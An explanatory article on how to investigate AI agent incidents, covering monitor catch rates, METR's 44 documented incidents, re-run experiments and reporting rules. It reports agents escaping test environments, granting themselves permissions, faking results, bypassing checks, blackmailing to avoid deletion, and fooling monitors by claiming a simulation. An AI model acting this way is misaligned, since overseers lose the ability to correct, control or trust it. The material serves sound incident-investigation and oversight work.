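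The formula works badly for rare events. In the example with 147 flagged runs, it correctly gives 7.5 real cases if the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%. At 0.09% it gives 25 cases, and at 0.11% it gives minus 10. Nobody is likely to know a screen's false-alarm rate that precisely.

For rare events, then, people have to read every flagged run. Once they have removed the false alarms, f drops out of the formula:

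p = confirmed cases / (s × number of runs)

With six confirmed cases and a catch rate of 80%, this gives about 1 in 18,800, assuming the readers never reject a real case.

### Measure how much the screen misses

One way to measure the catch rate, s, is to plant transcripts known to contain the event among ordinary ones and count how many of them the screen finds.

Anthropic tested part of the system that monitors its own staff's use of Claude by hiding five transcripts in a day's ordinary traffic. The transcripts came from an exercise in which people played a misbehaving model. The system flagged four of them for researchers, or 80%, but five cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. A system that catches only 34% of such cases would still find at least four out of five about 5% of the time. At that rate, six confirmed cases would imply about 18 real ones.

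The five transcripts tested only the second of the system's two stages, which filters what the first flags. If the first stage catches 90% of real cases and the second passes on 80% of those, the whole system catches 72%. In two real incidents, a Claude model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the second didn't pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more dangerous behaviour. A vendor searching for deleted databases could lose the cases it wanted in the same way.

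The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones. The same monitoring caught nearly all planted attacks of some kinds but almost none that used a human tester's best strategy. It could also miss far more attacks when long stretches of innocent activity surrounded them. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a screen should process transcripts that long in sections.

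A model's reasoning text can also cause the screen to miss incidents. When Anthropic tested whether one of its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It classified the actions as harmless because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

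If the reasoning had been removed, the monitor would have missed the incident with the internal research model, because it caught it only from the model's written statement in its reasoning that it had caused harm. It makes sense to screen each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to read any transcript that either pass flags.

The other way to estimate misses is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose the vendor screens 10,000 runs for a fairly common fault, such as reporting a job as finished when it isn't. The screen flags 300 runs, and readers confirm 240. They then read 500 of the 9,700 unflagged runs and find five more cases. That is 1%, which suggests that the screen missed about 97 cases altogether:

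s ≈ 240 / (240 + 97) ≈ 71%

Random samples are much less useful for rare events. If a search of 141,006 runs missed one or two cases, a sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. Even if the sample contained none, the usual limit for a test with no failures would still allow for up to about 420 missed cases. A search for rare events therefore depends mainly on planted cases and on reading more of the unflagged runs that most resemble known incidents.

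The same questions apply to a search that finds nothing. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. How much that rules out depends on how many runs METR scanned, how many of those runs allowed an agent to reach a third party, and how often the scan would have detected a hack.

Outsiders can't check any of this without the records. US congressman Greg Casar's office objected that, while Anthropic withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the July incidents. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets anyone study one incident, and agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks. To check that Anthropic's searches didn't miss other incidents, METR would need to look at runs those searches didn't flag.

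### METR's 44 incidents

Investigators can also collect incidents from many sources instead of searching one company's logs. In May 2026, METR published a report on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for this work. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, giving themselves extra permissions or faking results.

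METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the 44 came from:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

A collection like this is good evidence that certain behaviour has occurred, so a vendor can no longer dismiss it as purely hypothetical. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

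But the collection can't show how often agents do these things, because nobody knows how many runs the 44 came from. The rate would be about 1 in 227 if there were 10,000 runs, and about 1 in 227,000 if there were 10 million.

The number of runs wouldn't be enough to calculate a rate, because METR didn't try to include every incident. In its own tests, it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and picked the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public documents, it had an AI agent search for incidents and kept those described in enough detail. A rate would require all the cheating attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, as well as the runs in which nothing happened.

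Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The public documents contained seven times as many incidents from Anthropic as from OpenAI, but that may only mean that Anthropic published more detailed descriptions, and a company that published nothing would have added no incidents to the count.

The way METR found the incidents also affects what kinds appear in its collection. None of the 44 involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, but an incident in which an agent successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

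A smaller review can give a rate if it counts all its runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviewed 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 (about 8%). Those 10 runs contained 19 separate out-of-scope actions, 17 of which came from Mythos 5, mostly in one sustained line of activity. The 8% rate would be a poor forecast for another set of tests, especially one with a different mix of models.

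## Use re-runs and new tests to look for the cause

Suppose the retailer's investigator has confirmed that the agent deleted the "orders" database by matching a delete command in its transcript to the server's log. The records may still not explain why. The agent might have written in its reasoning that "orders" was an unused copy, without mentioning what gave it that idea. A test is often the best way to find the cause, even though it is weak evidence of what happened on Tuesday. To find out whether the agent would have deleted the database without a particular note or instruction, somebody has to remove it and run the agent again.

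The right fix depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it would look for a way around the filter. The post calls the first case a mistake and the second misalignment, which means the model knowingly violated the user's intent.

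It also lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors, such as training, the system prompt and scaffolding, belong to the agent wherever it is used. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Using the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

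The retailer's loss could have a cause in any of these groups.

| Group | Where the problem lies | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training | Training rewarded the agent for freeing as much space as possible |
| System | Scaffolding | A fault cut off the server's warning before it reached the model |
| Context | Task | "Tidy up the order system" didn't say what to keep |
| Context | Tools | The agent's password allowed it to delete live databases |
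| Context | Information | A note described the live tables as "obsolete, safe to drop" |
| Cognitive error | Observation | The agent overlooked that morning's orders |
| Cognitive error | Understanding | The agent saw the orders but treated them as test data |
| Cognitive error | Decision | The agent noted the risk and deleted the data without asking |
| Cognitive error | Action | The agent's plan named a copy, but its command named the original |

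Several of these can be true at once. Ezell and colleagues borrow from methods for studying accidents in fields such as aviation, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. The cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors come earlier in the chain. "The agent misunderstood a note" is therefore an incomplete explanation if the agent could also delete a live database without anyone's approval.

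In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the user's request helps mainly with investigating contextual factors, and the scaffolding's logs help mainly with system factors. The model's reasoning and actions can help with all three groups.

Without internal records, much about the cause of an incident can stay unknown. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but not why, because its design isn't public. They knew that the attacker's instructions were in an inbox Copilot could read, but not what kinds of email would have the same effect. They also couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed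 anyway.

That last uncertainty affects which repair would work. Labelling each piece of text with its source might help if the model treats an email's text as coming from its user, but would do little if it already distinguishes the two. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but an investigator would need the logs, the reasoning text and a history of changes to Copilot's defences to check whether the fix deals with the cause.

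### Run the agent again without changing anything

The retailer's investigator should first recreate Tuesday's session from the preserved records, with the same input, dated model version and settings. The tools should act on a copy of the database restored from the backup, on a network with no connection to the live system. The investigator then runs the agent many times without changing anything and counts the deletions. The investigator should decide beforehand what counts as a repeat, since the agent might delete a different live database.

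Suppose the agent deletes the database in three of 200 re-runs. The estimated rate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, only about 2.5% of such sets of 200 re-runs would have three or more deletions, and if it were 4.3%, only about 2.5% would have three or fewer.

This rate applies to one input, so it can differ greatly from the rate across all customers. If the vendor's agent wrongly deletes a database in 1 session in 100,000, even 0.3% is 300 times the usual rate. Something about Tuesday's session must have made a deletion much more likely, and the investigator can look for it.

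If the agent deletes nothing in 200 re-runs, its deletion rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three. A deletion with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run would fail to reappear in 200 re-runs 82% of the time, so this result wouldn't prove that the agent couldn't have done it, as the vendor might claim. A 95% chance of seeing such a deletion at least once would require about 3,000 re-runs. At 22 minutes each, they would take 1,100 hours of agent time, although many could run at once.

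Even when a failure certainly happened, it often doesn't recur in a few more attempts. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested small models as agents in a simulated back office for an online retailer. They had the agent retry the task from each of 124 failed runs twice, and in 46 cases it succeeded both times.

### Find where the risk rises

A re-run doesn't have to start at the beginning. The investigator can restore the session as it stood at several points and let the agent continue from each. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a binary search for very long runs, which means testing the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For the retailer, four starting points might give these invented results:

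| Restart from | What the agent has just done | Deletions in 200 re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | Received the request | 3 |
| 13:51 | Listed the tables | 5 |
| 13:56 | Read the note calling the tables "obsolete" | 124 |
| 14:01 | Written that it will remove "orders" | 178 |

The largest rise comes between 13:51 and 13:56, so the investigator should examine what happened in those five minutes. The low rate in re-runs from 13:40 would make sense if the agent rarely opens the note. A test that always started from the beginning could easily miss a danger that is obvious in re-runs from 13:56.

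Canale and Soulis use a similar method to test whether one different action would have rescued a failed run. They replay every recorded action up to a chosen step, check that each result matches the original exactly, and substitute a new action. They then have the same agent continue from that point five times. As a control, they repeat this with the agent's original action, because the agent might recover without the new action.

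Without the control, an investigator can easily overrate a repair. Suppose they replace the agent's next action at 13:56 with a request to count recent orders, and the database then survives in 90% of re-runs. It would have survived in 38% anyway, so the new action raised the survival rate by only 52 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis gave 13 AI models 62 failures that had proved hard to recover from by chance, and asked them to choose a step in each one and a new action to take there. Grok 4.7's choices raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points over the control, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

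Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't always identify the original cause. Replacing the delete command at 14:01 with a question to the retailer would probably save the database whether a note had misled the agent or the agent was following a habit from training. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model generate a step again, so no one has to choose a replacement. It then measures how the range of outcomes changes, which shows how much the outcome depended on what the model happened to do at that step.

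### Change one element at a time

The note is now the leading candidate for the cause. The investigator can restart from 13:56 with the note replaced by a neutral one, change nothing else, and compare the number of deletions with the 124 in the unchanged re-runs. If only six of 200 edited re-runs end in a deletion, the note's wording almost certainly contributed.

Running the same experiment from 13:40 would provide very little evidence, even if the unchanged re-runs produced three deletions and the edited ones produced none. If the edit had no effect, all three deletions would still fall among the unchanged re-runs about 12% of the time. The investigator would need about 3,100 re-runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit halves a deletion rate of 1.5%. When the starting rate is 62%, about 40 of each are enough.

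In some experiments, models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction was clearly an important cause, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

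Even a careful edit can give a misleading result. If the retailer's database contains a second copy of the note, removing the first may change nothing. Replacing the note with "live data, do not delete" would test the effect of a warning, not the effect of the original note. And if the note and a faulty report showing no recent orders were each enough to convince the agent that the database was unused, removing only one would leave the deletion rate high. The investigator would have to remove both to see their effect.

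Training changes can also cause a problem in combination. After GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI said that several changes had looked beneficial individually but might have contributed to the problem together. Anyone who tested those changes only one at a time could have concluded that none of them was a cause.

### Make the explanation predict something

*Model Incrimination*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, recommends using a model's reasoning text to find possible explanations, then changing the model's surroundings to test them. Nobody can look up the true reason for an action, so the paper relies on separate experiments that support the same explanation.

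*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises one case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit its work. The library already contained many type errors, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check against its instructions, and it often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

Kimi took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never said that another programmer in the same position should leave the errors alone, as it sometimes would have if it had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers concluded that Kimi was being lazy in a fairly literal sense.

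They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut, but Kimi didn't. This result is much weaker evidence, because Kimi might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

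AI models can do much of this work. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and collecting 30 responses to each version. One explanation was that a Gemma model had made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming the parameters should make the error rarer. Thirty responses are enough when an error is common, but if none of them contains the error, its true rate could still be almost 10%.

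Karvonen and colleagues also tested tools designed to read a model's internal activity. They asked other AI models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Models with access to the tools did no better than models that only read the transcript. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other.

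This affects how much weight to give Anthropic's revised explanation of its models' break-ins. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, that explanation used re-runs from the transcripts, probes outside the original context, and analysis of Claude's internal activity. The re-runs probably deserve the most weight on questions of cause. The internal evidence may still be useful, since Karvonen and colleagues studied simpler behaviours than the break-ins, but they recommend treating causal claims based on such evidence as only suggestive.

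### Why a re-run differs from the original

A model usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones, so two runs from the same starting point soon diverge. Reusing a recorded random seed can help reproduce a run, and so can setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely word. Neither guarantees the same output, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can affect the result. For example, if a computer rounds every result to two decimal places, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two small numbers together first gives a total of 1.01. A provider's servers may change the order depending on how many requests they are processing together. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after that may change too.

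Even without a model, the rest of the system can vary between runs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test result. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

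Most of the mismatches were small. In 25 runs, the first difference was in the text about when a login token expired, and at least 24 of those runs finished with the right database and test result. But a live agent reads such text and might react to it. Four other runs printed the right output but left different data in the database, so an investigator who compared only the output would have thought they were perfect copies.

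A reconstruction can pass every check and still differ from the original in a way that matters. In one case, two reconstructions had the same output and database contents, but wrote different data when given the same password-reset request, because their random-number generators were in different states. The retailer's investigator should compare the restored database with the backup, but can't assume from a match that everything relevant was restored.

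Sometimes the model is unavailable. METR couldn't run the main model from the Hugging Face attack, and according to OpenAI, its researchers couldn't either. Re-running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would show what Sol tends to do but could give a misleading picture of the main model. The agents were also reacting to messages from hundreds of others, so an investigator re-running one agent would have to supply the recorded messages. Those messages would no longer make sense if the agent acted differently than it did the first time.

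A model may also notice that it is in a reconstruction, perhaps because the date is wrong or a website doesn't respond. It might then behave better or worse than it did on Tuesday. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions research on Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour and deliberately misbehaved, apparently because they thought they were supposed to. The investigator should search the re-runs' reasoning text for signs that the model noticed the reconstruction, and report the deletion rate with and without those runs.

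### Re-runs with simulated tools

Investigators can't always re-run an agent in its original environment. A website may have changed since the incident, and letting the agent use a live payment system again could cause a second loss. Investigators can instead have another AI model simulate the tools' responses, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' coding-agent runs. A judge could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones once Williams and colleagues had given the simulator the recorded context and other aids.

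The recorded context is particularly useful for investigating an incident because, if the agent repeats a call from the original run, the simulator can return the original response, including any error. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulator that always reported success could remove the cause of the incident. The recorded context no longer helps in this way once the agent does something it didn't do in the original run.

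The result supports using simulated tools to study how a coding agent behaves without letting it touch live systems, but it doesn't show that the invented responses were correct. A simulator could produce a believable list of the retailer's tables that omits the misleading note, and the judge would have no reason to object. The test also compared only the last turn of each run, but an agent might notice small inconsistencies that build up over several turns.

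To investigate a single incident, a real copy of the database is better than a simulated one. If the investigator has to simulate something else, such as the cloud company's service, marking every invented response helps show whether the agent deletes the database only after receiving one. If so, the investigator may learn more from the re-runs about the simulator than about what caused Tuesday's incident.

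### METR's proposal for tracing causes into training

If the deletion rate stays high whatever the investigator changes, the cause may lie in the model's training. The retailer can't examine the training, and neither can the vendor if it rents the model from another company.

METR has proposed that AI companies track serious agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

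To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to use AI models to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the resulting model behaves, which applies the same one-change-at-a-time experiment to training.

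METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, which was outside its agreed scope. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. This explanation is plausible, and somebody with access to the training data could test it.

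Cost is one objection to going further. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days without examining the training. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and training a large model again without some of its data could cost far more. METR proposes reserving full investigations for the most serious incidents and first publishing the basic facts from a narrower investigation. Investigators could also search the training data before retraining, and stop if they find nothing relevant.

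Companies also want to keep their training methods secret. OpenAI redacted some details of the main model's training from METR's public report and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100. But OpenAI let the investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises, and METR could say publicly whether any redaction had removed something important to its conclusions. A similar arrangement could work for training data.

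This compromise still leaves a lot of control with the company. METR says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would presumably feel less of that pressure.

The hardest objection concerns security. To re-run a model that has broken into other companies' systems, somebody has to keep it working and put it back into a similar situation. Each additional person with access also makes theft of the model more likely. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the company's premises or through a specially built interface. They note that the UK and US government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

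Those precautions would help more against theft than against another escape, since the Hugging Face attack began in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Simulated tools could reduce the risk of escape by giving the agent no real network to attack, but they would make the re-run somewhat less realistic. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted access to it, which suggests that the model still exists and that a re-run of this kind remains possible.

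## State the finding and report it

Once the investigator has matched the delete command to the server's log and tested the likely causes, they have to write a finding for people who haven't seen the records, such as the vendor, an insurer or a judge. Some claims in the finding will have much better support than others. If the investigator states them all with the same confidence, readers can't tell which ones to rely on.

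### Grade each claim separately

The investigator can label each claim with the kind of evidence behind it:

- Shown by an effect record: the affected system recorded the change.
- Shown by the system's own log: the transcript or the scaffolding's log contains it, but no outside record confirms it.
- Inferred from several records: no single record proves it, but together they make it the best explanation.
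- Suggested by re-runs: the agent behaves this way when somebody repeats the session.
- Unknown: the evidence doesn't settle it.

The labels describe the type of evidence and don't rank claims by probability. An inference from three logs held by different companies can be more reliable than one line in a log that the vendor can edit.

Anthropic's assessment of the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 contains claims of several of these kinds. According to the assessment, the model published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security vendor's database. PyPI and the vendor could confirm those actions from their own records.

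The transcript also proves that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but not that it believed this. Re-runs suggest that the belief, if it existed, made little difference. In the re-runs, stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says its analysis of the model's internal activity "weakly suggested" a mismatch with what the model wrote. Anthropic also looked for a single root cause in training and didn't find one, so the cause is unknown.

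The wording should also distinguish what a model did once from what it tends to do. In one run, Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. It would be wrong to write "The model stops when it realises that its target is real", because in most of Anthropic's re-runs it carried on.

Anyone who reports that something didn't happen should explain whether the records would have shown it. METR saw no case in which an agent deliberately triggered a reset to wipe its recent history, but pointed out that a successful reset could have erased the evidence. It was still fairly confident that no such reset had succeeded, because the agents' messages described a long series of failures.

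A single verb can mislead too. OpenAI ran an experimental model in an internal test and told METR that it wasn't intended for production. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" the model in July 2026, which a reader would probably take to mean that the public could use it.

### Two findings about the deleted database

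The vendor might submit a finding like this:

> In 10,000 safety trials, our agent never wrongly deleted a database. The agent is therefore extremely unlikely to have deleted the retailer's data. The most likely explanation is human error.

The first sentence may be true, but it concerns other occasions. The second doesn't follow from it unless somebody has compared the agent's rate with the rates for the engineers and the script. In the third, the vendor blames two people without citing any record of what they did. The vendor could have written all three without opening a log, and wouldn't have to revise them whatever the log showed.

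The retailer could make the opposite mistake by arguing that the agent deleted the database in 124 of 200 re-runs and therefore must have deleted it on Tuesday.

A better finding makes smaller claims and gives the support for each:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The server deleted "orders" at 14:02 | Effect record: the server's log, and the missing files on the copied disk |
| The agent requested the deletion at 14:01 | The system's own log: a tool call in the transcript |
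| The agent's command deleted the data | Inferred: the same session number appears in the scaffolding's log and the server's log, and no other session sent a delete command |
| A note calling the tables "obsolete" contributed | Suggested by re-runs: 124 deletions in 200 with the note, 6 in 200 with a neutral one |
| Who wrote the note | Unknown |
| Whether anybody approved the command | Unknown |

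It would then describe its own limits:

> This finding covers 13:40 to 14:30 on Tuesday. The vendor supplied the transcript and the scaffolding's log, after removing other customers' names. The cloud company supplied the server's log. The record of approval settings has a gap from 13:44 to 13:46, so somebody could have switched approvals off then. We would change our conclusion about who deleted the data if we learned that another person or program could have used the agent's session.

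The vendor's 10,000 clean trials could go in a background section, but no row of the table depends on them. The finding also does not establish who was at fault. The agent sent the command, but the retailer had given it a password that allowed it to delete a live database, and the vendor may have recommended that setup.

### What a reader should ask for

A reader who can't see the records can still ask what period the finding covers, how much of the activity the investigators saw, who selected the data, what was removed before publication, and what would change the conclusion.

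Even a careful report can be ambiguous about the period it covers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives METR's period as 7 to 13 July, while METR says its agreed period began on 26 June. The difference matters less than it seems because nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. But a reader who saw only the agreed dates might assume that METR had examined late June just as closely. A good report gives both the agreed period and the period the data came from.

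Selected data is easiest to judge when the selection follows a rule that someone else could repeat. For METR's last visit, OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts for the message board's address and supplied those that matched. That is much better than having an employee pick transcripts by hand, though METR still depended on OpenAI to run the search. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and noticed no sign of redaction.

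A report with redactions needs to disclose both what the company had the right to remove and what it did remove. Two later METR reports on Anthropic show how far these can differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication entirely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

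| METR's work | What METR could use | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Transcripts, messages and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Some details of training, and most direct quotations from the reasoning |
| Anthropic's risk report | Only the internal report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

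Anthropic had the most power over the review of its risk report and removed nothing from it. In the last case, readers know METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details could help others speed up, which may be a good reason to withhold them.

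### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role. They settled on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to hide their actions?
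6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh and set the start and end dates. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. METR's own analysis supported the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope.

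METR couldn't investigate several questions that an outsider might consider important, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised the company's security, and whether the company's planned repairs would be enough. It also couldn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment apart from the free computing credits. OpenAI redacted the draft and commented on its structure, emphasis and tone. METR kept the right to describe the terms.

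After METR described in its drafts what was missing, OpenAI offered repeated visits, which probably improved the report more than any other term. Stating the limits of a finding can therefore be useful even before publication.

The fixed period probably did the most harm. METR had no access to transcripts from the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris argued that this break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was one of the three investigators.

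### Whether investigators should need an invitation

Critics want investigators who don't have to negotiate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told the Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. She thinks AI companies could give the same access.

The US National Transportation Safety Board is one possible model for such powers. After a plane crash, it can enter the site, inspect records and compel testimony, and it decides which questions to ask. The manufacturer can help establish the facts, but the board does its own analysis. A similar body could have demanded OpenAI's records from 19 July whether or not the company thought they were in scope.

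METR's case for voluntary access is mostly practical. OpenAI gave METR access while still conducting its own investigation. METR says its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its worry about discouraging future invitations makes sense while no US agency has the safety board's powers over AI companies.

This is a good argument for accepting an invitation when the alternative is no access, but a weak one against a legal right to investigate. Companies forced to cooperate might tell their staff to say as little as possible. Aviation law reduces that problem by keeping the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company is less likely to lose its case because it helped find the cause. A law for AI incidents could include a similar rule.

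Anthropic's later agreement gives METR more than OpenAI's did. In its September assessment of the four break-ins, Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and that employees may share confidential information with METR's staff. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but extending the eight-week agreement requires both sides' consent, so the company could still refuse.

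A separate arrangement covers general risk assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks and incidents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

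OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms for another, Apollo Research. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. That disclosure is valuable, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the overall structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment will cover misbehaviour in one large training run.

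### The Cruise collision

An investigator can have access to a recording and still miss what matters in it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise played video of the collision to regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended Cruise's permits. Its order of 24 October states that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't mention the second movement, which the department learned about from another agency. The department received the longer footage on 13 October.

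Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the company had probably tried to, but that a poor internet connection had likely kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it instead of pointing it out.

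Cruise also left the dragging out of required written crash reports, and the federal road safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty for this in a consent order in September 2024. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine.

The existing recording was good enough to show what the car had done, but the regulators needed to see the complete video and be told plainly that the car had moved again with a person underneath. When transcripts are as long as those from the Hugging Face attack, a company could hand over everything and an investigator could still miss the worst moment. The company should therefore include the full record with its report and say where in the record the most serious events appear.

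### What companies have to report

Current laws mostly require a description of an incident. The table lists the main rules for AI developers in California, New York and the European Union.

| Rule | Deadline | What the company must provide | Record of events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, and whether internal use was involved | No, only a description |
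| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short statement | No, only a description |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for the most widespread harm | A report, then an investigation with a risk assessment and corrective action | Not automatically, but authorities can request logs |
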